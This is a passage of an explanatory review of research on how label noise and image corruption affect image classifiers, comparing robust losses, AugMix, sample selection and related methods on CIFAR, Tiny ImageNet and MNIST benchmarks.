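The experiments compared four losses, each with and without AugMix. Cross-entropy was the baseline. The α-loss limits how much a label the network considers unlikely can affect training. NCE+RCE is a weighted sum of normalised cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy. Normalised cross-entropy divides the cross-entropy for the recorded label by the sum of the cross-entropies for all possible labels. Both parts meet Ghosh and colleagues' condition for tolerating symmetric noise, so their weighted sum does too.

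The fourth, focal loss, is an odd choice against wrong labels because it concentrates training on badly fitted images, many of which are mislabelled. It multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p(y))^γ, where p(y) is the probability the model gives the recorded label. Otstot and colleagues used γ = 5 throughout. At that setting, an image whose label has a probability of 0.02 keeps 90% of its cross-entropy loss, and one whose label has a probability of 0.9 keeps 0.001%. Otstot and colleagues included focal loss because earlier work had reported that it beat cross-entropy under label noise.

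The researchers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with noise rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. They tried symmetric noise, asymmetric noise and the human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N on the two CIFAR datasets, but only symmetric noise on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR network was a WideResNet-40-2, which has 40 layers and twice the usual number of channels. It trained for 100 epochs. Each result is the average of three runs.

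The test images came from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and the corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet. Otstot and colleagues averaged the errors over the 15 corruption types without dividing by AlexNet's errors, so their scores are plain error rates.

### Symmetric noise

These are the errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images after training with symmetric noise:

| Training | Clean labels | 20% noise | 40% noise |
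|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.57% | 40.45% | 50.94% |
| α-loss | 28.43% | 30.23% | 35.16% |
| AugMix, cross-entropy | 12.62% | 18.02% | 26.46% |
| AugMix, α-loss | 12.55% | 13.23% | 15.10% |

With clean labels, the α-loss gave no protection against corruption. Its error was 0.9 points higher than cross-entropy's, a gap about the size of the variation between repeats (a second set of three cross-entropy runs under the same conditions averaged 26.84%). The two losses were also within a point of each other on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. NCE+RCE and focal loss did worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, with errors of 30.0% and 33.8%.

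Training with 40% wrong labels more than doubled AugMix's error, but at that noise rate the error without AugMix was nearly twice as high. On corrupted images, an AugMix network trained with 40% wrong labels even made slightly fewer mistakes than an undefended network trained on clean labels (26.5% against 27.6%). With the α-loss alone, error on corrupted images never fell below 27.6% at any noise rate.

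The two defences worked best together. With both, 40% label noise raised the error on corrupted images by only 2.6 points.

### Separating the two effects

A network may misclassify a foggy picture of a horse because of the fog, or because it would have misclassified the clear picture too. Otstot and colleagues also report each CIFAR network's error on the ordinary test set, so we can subtract it from the error on corrupted images to find how many percentage points corruption adds.

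| Training | Clean-image error, clean labels | Clean-image error, 40% noise | Added by corruption, clean labels | Added by corruption, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.4% | 28.2% | 22.2 | 22.7 |
| α-loss | 6.2% | 11.4% | 22.3 | 23.8 |
| AugMix, cross-entropy | 4.7% | 18.3% | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| AugMix, α-loss | 5.2% | 8.4% | 7.4 | 6.7 |

Without a defence, 40% label noise raised the error on clean images by 22.9 points. Corrupting the images added about another 22 points, with or without label noise.

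The α-loss, a defence against label noise, cut the harm from label noise by about 77%, to 5.2 points, but did not change the harm from corruption. Its 15.8-point gain on corrupted images at 40% noise therefore comes entirely from classifying clean images better. AugMix cut the harm from corruption by about 64% and the harm from label noise by about 40%, so the corruption defence partly carried over to label noise.

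This follows from what each method changes in training. The α-loss changes only the influence of each label, so it does nothing to stop a network from recognising horses by fine texture that blur removes. AugMix changes the pictures and trains the network to give the same answer for a sheared, posterised horse as for the original, so the network must rely on features that survive the alteration. Those features are also less useful for memorising a particular photograph.

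AugMix only partly protects a network against wrong labels, because the network can still memorise the wrong label of the original picture, which these experiments varied only by mirroring.

Since both defences reduce the damage from wrong labels, their gains overlap. At 40% noise, AugMix alone lowered the error on corrupted images by 24.5 points and the α-loss alone by 15.8, but together they lowered it by 35.8, less than the sum of 40.3. The tuning results fit this explanation. The best α on CIFAR-10 was 3 without AugMix and 2 with it, and on CIFAR-100 it was 2 without and 1.3 with. Values closer to 1 make the loss more like ordinary cross-entropy, so networks trained with AugMix needed a less robust loss. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the best α was 2 with or without AugMix.

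One weakness of subtracting clean error from corrupted error is that corruption can't add errors on images the network already gets wrong. An alternative is to divide accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. For the undefended CIFAR-10 network, this ratio fell from 77% with clean labels to 68% with 40% noise, so by this measure wrong labels did make the network more fragile. With the α-loss it fell from 76% to 73%, and with AugMix from 92% to 90%. A robust loss may therefore prevent some of the fragility that wrong labels cause, but it does not reduce the much larger amount present even with clean labels.

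The choice of measure matters more on CIFAR-100. As the noise rate rose from 0% to 40%, the error that corruption added to the undefended network fell from 29 to 22 points, but the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy also fell, from 61% to 55%. The added error fell because the network trained at 40% noise already got half of the clean images wrong, which left fewer correct predictions that corruption could change.

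On Tiny ImageNet, AugMix reduced error on corrupted images much more than the α-loss did. At 40% symmetric label noise, that error was 65.3% with cross-entropy, 61.6% with the α-loss, 49.2% with AugMix and 46.0% with both.

### Concentrated errors and human labels

Symmetric noise is the easiest case for a robust loss, so the next table gives errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images for harder kinds of noise. The first two columns have about the same number of wrong labels, because the fixed list of plausible mistakes covers only half the classes.

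| Training | 20% symmetric | 40% asymmetric | Human "Random 1" (17% wrong) | Human "Worst" (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 40.5% | 38.4% | 37.6% | 49.3% |
| α-loss | 30.2% | 39.1% | 30.7% | 39.9% |
| NCE+RCE | 31.8% | 36.9% | 31.1% | 38.1% |
| AugMix, cross-entropy | 18.0% | 20.3% | 18.6% | 29.7% |
| AugMix, α-loss | 13.2% | 18.0% | 14.1% | 21.3% |
| AugMix, NCE+RCE | 13.9% | 18.3% | 14.2% | 18.1% |

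Under asymmetric noise, the α-loss was 2.3 points ahead of cross-entropy at a 30% rate but 0.7 points behind at 40%. Birrell and Ebrahimi found that the equivalent generalised cross-entropy did no better than cross-entropy on clean images under asymmetric noise.

AugMix lost much less of its advantage under asymmetric noise, where it lowered the cross-entropy network's error by 18 points, compared with 22 under symmetric noise. Unlike a robust loss, which relies on the wrong labels being spread over many classes, AugMix does not depend on which wrong label an image has. The α-loss became useful again when combined with AugMix, with an error 2.3 points below that of AugMix alone. This may be because it then used the milder setting of α = 2, or because AugMix had already slowed the memorisation.

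Results with the first set of human labels were close to those with 20% symmetric noise. The defended networks had higher error with the "Worst" set than with symmetric noise at the same 40% rate. The error was 29.7% against 26.5% for AugMix with cross-entropy, and 18.1% against 15.2% for AugMix with NCE+RCE. On CIFAR-100N, where 40% of the labels are also wrong, even the best combination misclassified 48.8% of the corrupted images.

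Otstot and colleagues conclude that AugMix with a robust loss beat the other three options under every kind of noise, but that comparison averages over the three robust losses. Focal loss with AugMix was no better than cross-entropy with AugMix at 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100 or at 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10. They also found that no loss was best everywhere. For human labels on CIFAR-10, the α-loss did best on the "Aggregate" set, focal loss on the three "Random" sets and NCE+RCE on "Worst". The margins on the "Random" sets were under one point, so only the advantage of NCE+RCE on "Worst" matters much in practice.

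### Cropping against wrong labels

AugMix partly succeeded, but it is unclear whether any augmentation would have helped. Pereira, Carneiro and Cordeiro (2022), in *A Study on the Impact of Data Augmentation*, trained a ResNet-18 on noisy labels with 13 classical alterations, six newer methods including AugMix, and various combinations. They tested only on clean images. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 accuracies under symmetric noise. "Best" is the highest accuracy at any epoch and "last" is the accuracy at the end of training.

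| Augmentation | 20% noise, best | 50% noise, best | 50% noise, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 63.0% | 39.7% |
| Posterising | 72.5% | 62.9% | 39.4% |
| AugMix | 75.4% | 65.5% | 43.6% |
| Random cropping | 82.0% | 76.0% | 54.9% |
| AugMix and cropping | 83.3% | 77.5% | 64.0% |
| Cropping, shifting and shearing | 82.7% | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| All 13 classical alterations | 64.7% | 51.1% | 47.4% |

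Random cropping alone added 9 points at 20% label noise and 13 at 50%, while AugMix alone added less than 3. Augmentations that move the picture helped, but posterising, which only changes the colours, did not. This is probably because shifting a picture changes the value of almost every pixel, so the network can't tie a wrong label to one fixed pattern. The drop from best to last accuracy, which shows how much the network memorised late in training, was 23 points at 50% noise with no augmentation and 5 with cropping, shifting and shearing together.

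Apart from AugMix, Otstot and colleagues list random mirroring as their only alteration of the CIFAR images, so their baseline had no cropping. AugMix's operations include shifting and shearing, which may account for a good part of its 40% cut in label-noise damage. In Pereira and colleagues' experiments, adding AugMix to a network that already used cropping gained only 1.3 to 1.4 points at its best epoch. Their description of AugMix mentions the mixed images but not the consistency loss, so they may have tested a weaker version. Still, cropping in Otstot and colleagues' baseline would probably have narrowed AugMix's lead on clean images, though there is less reason to expect cropping to reduce the harm from corruption.

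Augmentation can lower accuracy. With 20% noise, a network trained with all 13 alterations together scored 8 points below one trained with none, and with 80% noise it scored at chance level. On MNIST with 50% noise, a network trained with AugMix alone finished at 67.3% accuracy, against 79.2% with no augmentation.

Augmentation can also help networks already trained with a strong defence against label noise. Pereira and colleagues replaced the Mixup step in DivideMix with CutMix and added AutoAugment, a set of image alterations chosen by automated search. On CIFAR-100, the best accuracy rose from 54.3% to 60.3% with 80% symmetric noise, and from 60.6% to 66.7% with 40% asymmetric noise. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs with real label errors, the same changes lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 70.0%, while adding AutoAugment and keeping Mixup raised it from 74.3% to 75.1%. The best choice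 of augmentation therefore depends on the dataset.

*Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces Robust LR, which estimates from the loss how likely each label is to be correct, as DivideMix does, and trains on a blend of that label and the network's own prediction. It uses mild cropping and mirroring when it estimates the loss and makes the prediction, and strong augmentation only when the network learns. Without strong augmentation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.8% to 88.1% at a stated 50% symmetric noise and from 92.8% to 48.7% at a stated 90%. (The random replacement labels can include the correct one, so about 81% of labels are wrong at a stated 90%.) At all four noise rates tested, removing strong augmentation reduced best-epoch accuracy more than removing any other component.

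Using two strengths of alteration makes sense for a method that selects by loss, because strong alterations would also raise the loss on correctly labelled pictures and make wrong labels harder to spot.

### Why a consistency loss can resist memorisation

Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise*, found a reason why a consistency loss helps with label noise even though it doesn't favour the right answer over a wrong one. They measured consistency as the share of CIFAR-100 training images for which a network predicted the same class for the original and an altered version. As networks trained with cross-entropy memorised wrong labels, consistency fell, and it fell further on mislabelled images than on correctly labelled ones. A network that has memorised a wrong label tends to predict it for the exact image but not for slight variations,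 so penalising inconsistency discourages memorisation.

They built a loss on this, similar to AugMix's. If y is the recorded label as a set of probabilities (1 for its class and 0 for the rest), and p₁ and p₂ are the predictions for two altered versions of an image, the loss is

JS_π(y, (p₁ + p₂)/2) + (1 − π) · JS_½(p₁, p₂).

JS_π is a Jensen-Shannon divergence that weights its two arguments by π and 1 − π. The first term compares the label with the average prediction, and the second is the consistency loss. Unlike AugMix, this loss uses a Jensen-Shannon divergence for both terms. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), by the same two researchers, shows that the label term interpolates between cross-entropy and mean absolute error, so it is itself a robust loss.

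Englesson and Azizpour then tested which part of the loss improved accuracy, using CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise. Comparing the label with a single prediction gave an accuracy of 71.0%. Using the average of two predictions gave 68.7%, and adding the consistency term to that gave 74.3%. Because they had added the noise themselves, they could also apply the full loss to only the mislabelled images, which gave 74.1%, or only the correctly labelled ones, which gave 72.9%. Applying it to neither gave 71.5%, so most of the benefit came from the mislabelled images, as expected from the explanation.

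The consistency term helped most where robust losses fail. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 49.5% with cross-entropy, 51.5% with generalised cross-entropy and 49.4% with the label term alone. Adding the consistency term raised it to 63.7%. This is further evidence that AugMix keeps working when label errors are concentrated because part of its loss doesn't depend on the labels. But on CIFAR-10 under the same kind of noise, the term added less than two points.

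### What the crossed test leaves open

Otstot and colleagues tuned each robust loss on 20% symmetric noise to see whether the settings would carry over to other noise rates and patterns. The robust losses might have done better under asymmetric noise if tuned for it. The best γ for focal loss was always 5, the largest value they tried, so a larger one might have been better. They also chose the settings by error on corrupted images, which slightly favours the robust losses over cross-entropy because cross-entropy has no loss parameters to tune.

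Their experiment also doesn't show whether the α-loss failed on corrupted images because the fault was in the images rather than the labels, or because the training images were uncorrupted. Separating these explanations requires training on corrupted images.

The crossed test also left out methods that select examples by their loss, which are well ahead on clean images. *XMix* (2026) lists 92.6% accuracy for DivideMix on CIFAR-10 with the "Worst" human labels. The best network in the crossed test, AugMix with NCE+RCE, reached 87.2% with those labels. The networks and training schedules differ, so the gap is only a rough guide.

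As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published CIFAR-10-C scores for a network trained with Co-teaching or DivideMix. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* discusses both methods and both corruption benchmarks but does not set out to measure accuracy under corruption.

With the "Worst" labels, corruption added 19 to 21 points of error to the networks trained without AugMix and 5 to 7 points to those trained with it. If it added 20 points to DivideMix's 7.4% error on clean images, DivideMix would misclassify about 27% of corrupted images, clearly more than the 18.1% for AugMix with NCE+RCE. If it added only 6 points, DivideMix would do better than that combination, with an error of about 13%. The first outcome seems more likely, because DivideMix's standard augmentations are cropping, mirroring and Mixup, and in Siedel and colleagues' experiments Mixup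 and CutMix together raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by only three points.

The closest existing evidence concerns changes of visual domain, not blur or fog. Wang and colleagues used VLCS, which combines four photograph collections with the same five classes and contains many real label errors. They trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on three collections and tested them on the fourth. Ordinary training reached 84.6% on the unseen collection, while four label-noise methods, including ELR, scored between 82.3% and 84.0%. On the collections used in training, ELR and a selection method called UNICON beat ordinary training by 1.8 and 1.4 points. These two methods therefore helped only on familiar collections, much as the α-loss helped on clean images but not on corrupted ones. On a set of microscope images, some of the four methods scored above ordinary training and others below it.

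On VLCS, UNICON's loss-based selection took most of its supposedly correct examples from the LabelMe collection and treated most of the SUN09 collection as mislabelled. By Wang and colleagues' count, however, about 60% of the LabelMe images had label problems, against 43% in SUN09. The method had evidently selected more from the collection that was easier to learn, not the one with better labels. If a training set mixed foggy and clear images, selection by loss might likewise treat the foggy ones as mislabelled.

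Wang and colleagues also tested the reverse, applying methods designed for unfamiliar domains to data with wrong labels. One of these, SAGM, beat ordinary training on an unseen domain of the Office-Home dataset by 3.5 points with clean labels and by 5.4 with 40% asymmetric noise. On photographs from wildlife cameras, it led by 5 points with clean labels but trailed by 2.9 at 40% noise. AugMix's benefit was more reliable, holding in every condition of the crossed test, but those conditions all used small images and one family of corruptions.

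A label-noise method's accuracy on clean images and its robustness usually rise together. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this relationship can reverse when the training data has label noise and the images contain irrelevant features that the network can rely on. The paper proves a lower bound on the error for a linear classifier and demonstrates the reversal on real datasets. The CIFAR-10 results contain at most a hint of this reversal. Under 40% asymmetric noise, the α-loss had a lower error than cross-entropy on clean images (19.3% against 20.7%). Its error on corrupted images was slightly higher, but that difference was within the variation between runs. DivideMix's lead on clean images is therefore weak evidence about how it would do on CIFAR-10-C.

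## Training on degraded images whose labels are correct

The crossed test added blur and fog only after training. Many real image collections contain degraded photographs from the start, and their labels may be correct. Small-loss selection, which trains only on examples that a network fits easily, could wrongly exclude these photographs as mislabelled.

### Would small-loss selection discard foggy images?

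Suppose a tenth of the horse photographs in a training set show horses in thick fog, all correctly labelled. Early in training, a network might give "horse" a probability of 0.15 for one of them, a loss of 1.9. For a clear photograph of a deer mislabelled "horse", it might give "horse" 0.20, a loss of 1.6. Co-teaching would discard the foggy horse first because its loss is higher. Its two networks would then train on few foggy horses, their loss on those pictures would stay high, and the final classifier would have learned to recognise horses mainly from clear pictures.

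This is an inference from how the selection works, and nobody appears to have tested it by running Co-teaching on a mixture of clear and foggy images with correct labels. Other correctly labelled images do behave this way. When Ma and colleagues ran Co-teaching on skin-lesion images with 20% instance-dependent noise, the correctly labelled images in two of the rarer classes had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images.

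A degraded image does not necessarily have a high loss, so defences that use high loss to find bad training examples can miss it. Majidi, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Exponentiated Gradient Reweighting for Robust Training Under Label Noise and Beyond*, blurred 40% of the training images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The blur reduced test accuracy from 91.4% to 89.1%, but throughout training the network's average loss was about the same on the blurred images as on the sharp ones. When 40% of the labels were wrong instead, the mislabelled images had clearly higher losses.

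*Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) tests a method that shrinks a training set to save computation. When 20% to 40% of the images in CIFAR-100 were degraded in one of five ways, the method removed those with fog and Gaussian noise first, as the hardest. Small-loss selection would therefore probably keep mildly blurred images and discard those with thick fog. This matters when the damage is strong enough to raise the loss but not strong enough to hide the object.

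Majidi and colleagues degraded every ImageNet training image by a varying amount, which lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 72.6% to 70.9% with JPEG compression and to 71.0% with blur. They then trained with DCL, a label-noise defence that learns from the training loss how much weight to give each example. DCL had recovered 1.9 of the 7.2 points lost when 40% of the labels were wrong, but on the degraded images it scored about 0.2 points below undefended training. That gap is hardly larger than the variation between runs, so DCL had no clear effect here. Weighting the images by a separate measure of picture quality gained 1.1 points on blurred Fashion-MNIST images, but only 0.2 on ImageNet.

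In *Learning from Noisy Data with Robust Representation Learning*, Li, Xiong and Hoi (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric label noise, both with the original images and with fog, snow, motion blur or Gaussian noise applied to every training image. DivideMix, which separates examples by loss, scored 93.6% with wrong labels alone and 89.8% with wrong labels and degraded images, where an undefended network scored 53.8%. DivideMix still worked well on degraded images, but the test can't show whether it would have selected clear images over degraded ones, because every training image was degraded. The test also has no control with degraded images and correct labels, so it can't show how much of the 3.8-point drop came from the selection.

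Both studies measured accuracy on clean test images, where training on foggy images is of little use. Discarding the foggy images may even improve accuracy there. *A CLIP-Powered Framework for Robust and Generalizable Data Selection* (2024) reports that selection methods favouring difficult examples are more likely to pick corrupted images, and that this lowers accuracy. The harm from discarding foggy images would show up on foggy test images, which neither study used.

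If the foggy images are worth keeping, a better signal than the loss might help retain them. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tracks how a network's predictions change during early training. For each example, the method computes the gap between the probability of the recorded label and that of every other class, and keeps the example if a statistical test finds that all these gaps tend to grow. On the "Worst" human labels of CIFAR-10N, the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class for correctly labelled dogs, even those with high loss. For cats labelled "dog", the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster than that of "dog".

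This is because correct labels on similar images push the network in the same direction, while wrong labels mostly do not. A foggy image of a horse might pass this test, because training on clear horse images should slowly raise the network's "horse" probability for the foggy one too. Pan and colleagues tested hard images in general but did not add fog.

### Sampling the hardest examples on purpose

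Some training methods spend more time on the high-loss examples that small-loss selection would drop, on the theory that a network has nothing left to learn from the easy ones.

*When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) studies one such method, Selective Backprop. The method computes the loss on every image and trains on the image with probability p^β, where p is the fraction of recent losses that are lower. With β = 1, the network trains on about half of the images. It always uses the image with the highest loss, uses one with the median loss half of the time, and never uses the one with the lowest. With β = 2, it trains on about a third.

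Hu and colleagues trained a large Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 after spoiling 25% or 50% of the training examples in one of three ways:

- They replaced the label with a random one, which could be the original, so 25% random labels means 22.5% wrong labels.
- They replaced every pixel with a random number from a normal distribution that had the same mean and variance as the original image.
- They shuffled the pixels, using the same rearrangement for every spoiled image.

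The table gives the lowest test error of each run, averaged over five runs.

| Spoiled training examples | Standard training | Selective Backprop, half used | Selective Backprop, a third used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 25% random labels | 8.5% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| 50% random labels | 13.3% | 14.7% | 33.7% |
| 25% random pixels | 5.3% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| 50% random pixels | 6.7% | 8.5% | 17.9% |
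| 25% shuffled pixels | 5.0% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| 50% shuffled pixels | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% |

On the clean dataset, Selective Backprop cut training updates by two thirds with almost no loss of accuracy. The images it selected most often had unusual compositions, and the ones it skipped resembled one another. On the corrupted datasets, it selected corrupted examples disproportionately often for all three types of corruption. When it used a third of the images, it did not come within 20% of standard training's error on any corrupted dataset.

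Hu and colleagues also tested an importance-sampling method that switches on only when it estimates that favouring some examples will make the updates less variable. Its error mostly stayed close to that of standard training, but its 1.7- to 1.8-fold saving almost disappeared, probably because the method was off most of the time.

In the standard-training column, where no selection is used, random labels on a quarter of the examples doubled the error, while random pixels on a quarter of them added one point. The random pixels did little harm because the network can memorise them without changing its answers for real photographs. Some of the added error comes from having fewer usable pictures.

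Hu and colleagues then replaced the loss with the entropy of the network's prediction, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes and does not depend on the recorded label. With 50% random labels, the modified method came within 20% of standard training's error using half the updates. With 50% random pixels, it did slightly worse than the loss-based version, probably because a network can make a confident prediction for a clear image of a horse whatever its label, but has no basis for one when the pixels are random.

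### How much of the picture is left

Discarding an image of random pixels is the right decision, because only its average brightness and contrast still relate to the label. A foggy image of a horse is worth keeping, because it still shows a horse. The shuffled images fall in between. Nobody could recognise one, but the pixels are rearranged in the same way each time, so no information is lost. A convolutional network can use very little of that information, because it looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels, which the shuffling separates.

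Some researchers treat badly damaged images as a kind of label noise. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) defines open-set noise as training images that belong to none of the classes, and counts severely damaged images among them. The paper replaces 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images with damaged ones and compares several defences, including two versions of loss correction, "forward", which adjusts the network's predictions, and "backward", which adjusts the loss. The paper's own method gives less weight to images whose internal representations lie far from those of other images with the same label.

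| Damage | No defence | Backward | Forward | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy Gaussian noise | 62.0% | 55.0% | 72.7% | 80.4% |
| 75% of the image set to black or white | 57.4% | 50.2% | 63.8% | 74.5% |
| Shrunk to 4×4 pixels and enlarged | 56.9% | 49.6% | 62.7% | 77.3% |

The same network reached 84.9% on undamaged data and 62.4% with 40% symmetric label noise. So damaged images hurt it at least as much as wrong labels did, whereas Hu and colleagues found that damaged images did far less harm than wrong labels. Among other differences between the experiments, the 2018 network was small and trained without cropping or mirroring, which makes memorisation easier. If a damaged image replaced an original other than its own, some images would also have had wrong labels.

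Forward correction gained 6 to 11 points even though it assumes that labels change at random between known classes, which was not the case here. Backward correction lost about 7 points on each kind of damage. A label-noise defence can therefore help with damaged training images, but these results give no simple rule for predicting which one will.

### Distance to the decision boundary

A trained classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. The surface between regions is its decision boundary, and an image's margin is its distance to the nearest point on that boundary. Classifiers with large margins are usually accurate on new data, because an image can change a good deal before the prediction changes.

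In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) measured how wrong labels and ruined images affect margins. They corrupted training sets in one of two ways, either giving some images random wrong labels or keeping the labels and replacing each image with random pixels of the same mean and standard deviation. They corrupted 20% of the training images for fully connected networks of many widths on MNIST, and 10% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. To measure the margins, they searched, for each of 10,000 training images, for the closest point at which the network rated its predicted class and another class equally. They excluded images that the network had not fitted.

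Both kinds of faulty example had much smaller margins than the clean examples in the same network. Wrong labels also shrank the clean examples' margins considerably, but random images left them nearly as large as in a network trained on clean data, especially in wide networks. On MNIST, only wrong labels noticeably raised the error on new images. Theunissen and colleagues say more broadly that only label corruption significantly affects generalisation, but their CIFAR-10 networks also did noticeably worse after training on random images.

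Wrong labels can reduce margins by giving different labels to images that are close together. Once a network has fitted two training images with different labels, they must lie on opposite sides of the boundary, so neither margin can exceed the distance between them. If two nearly identical horse photographs are labelled "horse" and "deer", the boundary has to pass through the narrow gap between them. To test this explanation, Theunissen and colleagues measured the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour with a different label, before and after adding wrong labels. The distance fell sharply for many images, both clean and mislabelled. In a large MNIST network, the clean and mislabelled images with the smallest margins also lay close to one another. The pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10.

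This explanation fails for random images. On MNIST, these images lie very far from everything else, so their margins could be large, but those margins are small. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that once the network classifies such a remote image correctly, nothing nearby causes training to push the boundary further away. They also suggest that clean margins shrink slightly because memorising the random images uses some of the network's capacity. This fits the finding that the shrinkage disappeared in the widest MNIST networks.

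The MNIST networks with wrong labels trained for 1,000 epochs and the others for 100, because wrong labels took longer to fit. Training time may itself affect margins, which complicates the comparison.

### Learning from images that are mostly noise

Heavily degraded images can still be useful for training. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They gave each pixel in the training images a probability p of being replaced by a random value, kept the labels and tested on clean images. Even with 75% of the pixels replaced, when a person can hardly recognise the images, the networks reached about 80% to 90% accuracy on MNIST and 70% to 80% on the other two sets. Accuracy fell to the 10% expected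 from guessing only when p was close to 1.

They explain this by saying that such a network acts as a centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose average it most resembles.

1. An infinitely wide network trained with squared error gives the same answers as kernel regression. Its score for a class is a weighted sum over the training labels, in which the weights depend on a measure of similarity between images, called the neural tangent kernel.
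2. For a fully connected network, this similarity depends on the images only through their overlaps, the average product of corresponding pixel values. More layers change how similarity depends on overlap but use no other information about the images.
3. When p = 1, every training image is pure noise. Apart from chance fluctuations, a test image overlaps equally with all of them, so no class is favoured.
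4. When a small share 1 − p of pixels survives, the expected overlap between a test image and a training image rises by 1 − p times the overlap with the clean original. The overlap between two training images rises only by (1 − p)², because a pixel has to survive in both, so the calculation can ignore it.
5. Adding up the contributions within a class replaces the individual images with their average.

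For a test image x with d pixels, the part of the score that differs systematically between classes is then proportional to

(1 − p) · (1/d) · Σ x(k) · (mᵢ(k) − m(k)), summed over the pixels k,

where mᵢ is the average clean image of class i and m is the average of all clean images. The network picks the class with the highest score. It has never seen a clean image, but the noise differs from one training image to the next and largely cancels in the sum. Depth, activation function and noise distribution change only the constants in front.

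Chance fluctuations can obscure this signal. The calculation predicts a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to (1 − p)² · d · N/C, where 1 − p is the fraction of pixels that survive and N/C is the number of training images per class. If half as many pixels survive, the network therefore needs four times as many images to compensate.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues checked the theory on networks with 2,048 units per layer, using 4,000 training images. After they fitted three constants to the outputs at p = 0.97, the formula matched the networks' average outputs almost exactly and reproduced the fall in accuracy as p rose from 0.9 to 1. The formula became less accurate below about p = 0.9, so it does not describe the moderate damage found in most real photographs. When the researchers varied the number of images and pixels, the signal-to-noise ratio grew as the product of the two numbers raised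 to the power 1.03, where the theory predicted a power of 1.

The accuracy also depends on the dataset. Digits and garments are centred and fill the frame in similar ways, so the average picture of a class is still recognisable. Horses in photographs face both ways against varied backgrounds, so their average is probably close to a brown blur. Tahmassebpur and colleagues don't expect robustness on every dataset, and they did not test CIFAR-10 or convolutional networks.

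### Why wrong labels do more lasting damage

Symmetric label noise weakens the same class averages. With K classes of equal size and a noise rate r, the average image recorded as class i differs from the overall average by

(1 − rK/(K − 1)) · (mᵢ − m).

With ten classes, 40% label noise shrinks the difference between class averages to 0.56 of its original size. Replacing 44% of the pixels with random values shrinks it by the same amount. A classifier that used only these averages would still work with either fault, and with enough images it would lose little accuracy.

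Real networks learn more than averages, and what they memorise differs between the two faults. Kernel regression fits every training label exactly, so in the centroid calculation it memorises the random pixels too. But a clean test image overlaps with random pixels only by chance, and that overlap shrinks as the number of pixels grows. A clear image of a horse labelled "deer" overlaps strongly with other horse images, so memorising it changes the predictions for real images nearby. In the theory of *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, this memorisation happens in the second stage of training, when test accuracy falls. Theunissen and colleagues found shrunken margins around clean images, which is consistent with this effect.

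Degraded training images can be fairly harmless to a network that will see only clean images, and they are useful when it will see degraded ones. Tahmassebpur and colleagues varied the share of pixels replaced with random ones separately in the training and test images of MNIST, drawing new random pixels each time the network saw a training image. For each level of damage in the test images, accuracy was highest when the training images had about the same level. Averaged over all test levels, accuracy was highest when about 65% of the training pixels were replaced. If a classifier's users have damaged pictures, a selection rule that drops the most damaged training images would move the training set away from this match.

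## Wrong labels caused by degraded images

The degraded training images in the previous experiments mostly had correct labels. But degradation can also cause wrong labels, because an annotator who sees only a grainy picture of a bird may take it for a frog. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, June 2026) builds training sets whose wrong labels arise in this way. The benchmark is called CILN, short for corruption-induced label noise.

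### From a damaged image to a wrong label

CILN starts from images with reliable labels. It also needs a corruption type, a severity and a pool of trained classifiers, which act as the annotators. It then processes each image as follows:

1. It applies the corruption to the image.
2. Each classifier predicts a probability for every class from the corrupted image.
3. CILN averages these probabilities into a "soft" label and stores it with the clean image, the corrupted image and the true class.
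4. Most training methods need a single class, so for each image the researchers pick one classifier at random and use its top prediction as the training label.

If three of the four classifiers recognise a grainy bird and the fourth classifies it as a frog, the bird has a one in four chance of entering the training set with the label "frog". The noise rate is therefore the classifiers' average error rate on the corrupted images, and researchers can change it only by changing the corruption or the pool of classifiers.

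The CIFAR-10 pool consists of two convolutional networks (ResNet-20 and WRN-28-10), the vision transformer DeiT3-Small, and CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. The 15 corruption types of CIFAR-10-C at severities 1, 3 and 5 give 45 settings, each with 22,500 images. Noise rates across these settings range from 8.3% to 75.0%. CILN also has 30 settings for MNIST and 15 for Adult, a table of census records, but Islam and colleagues tested label-noise defences only on CIFAR-10.

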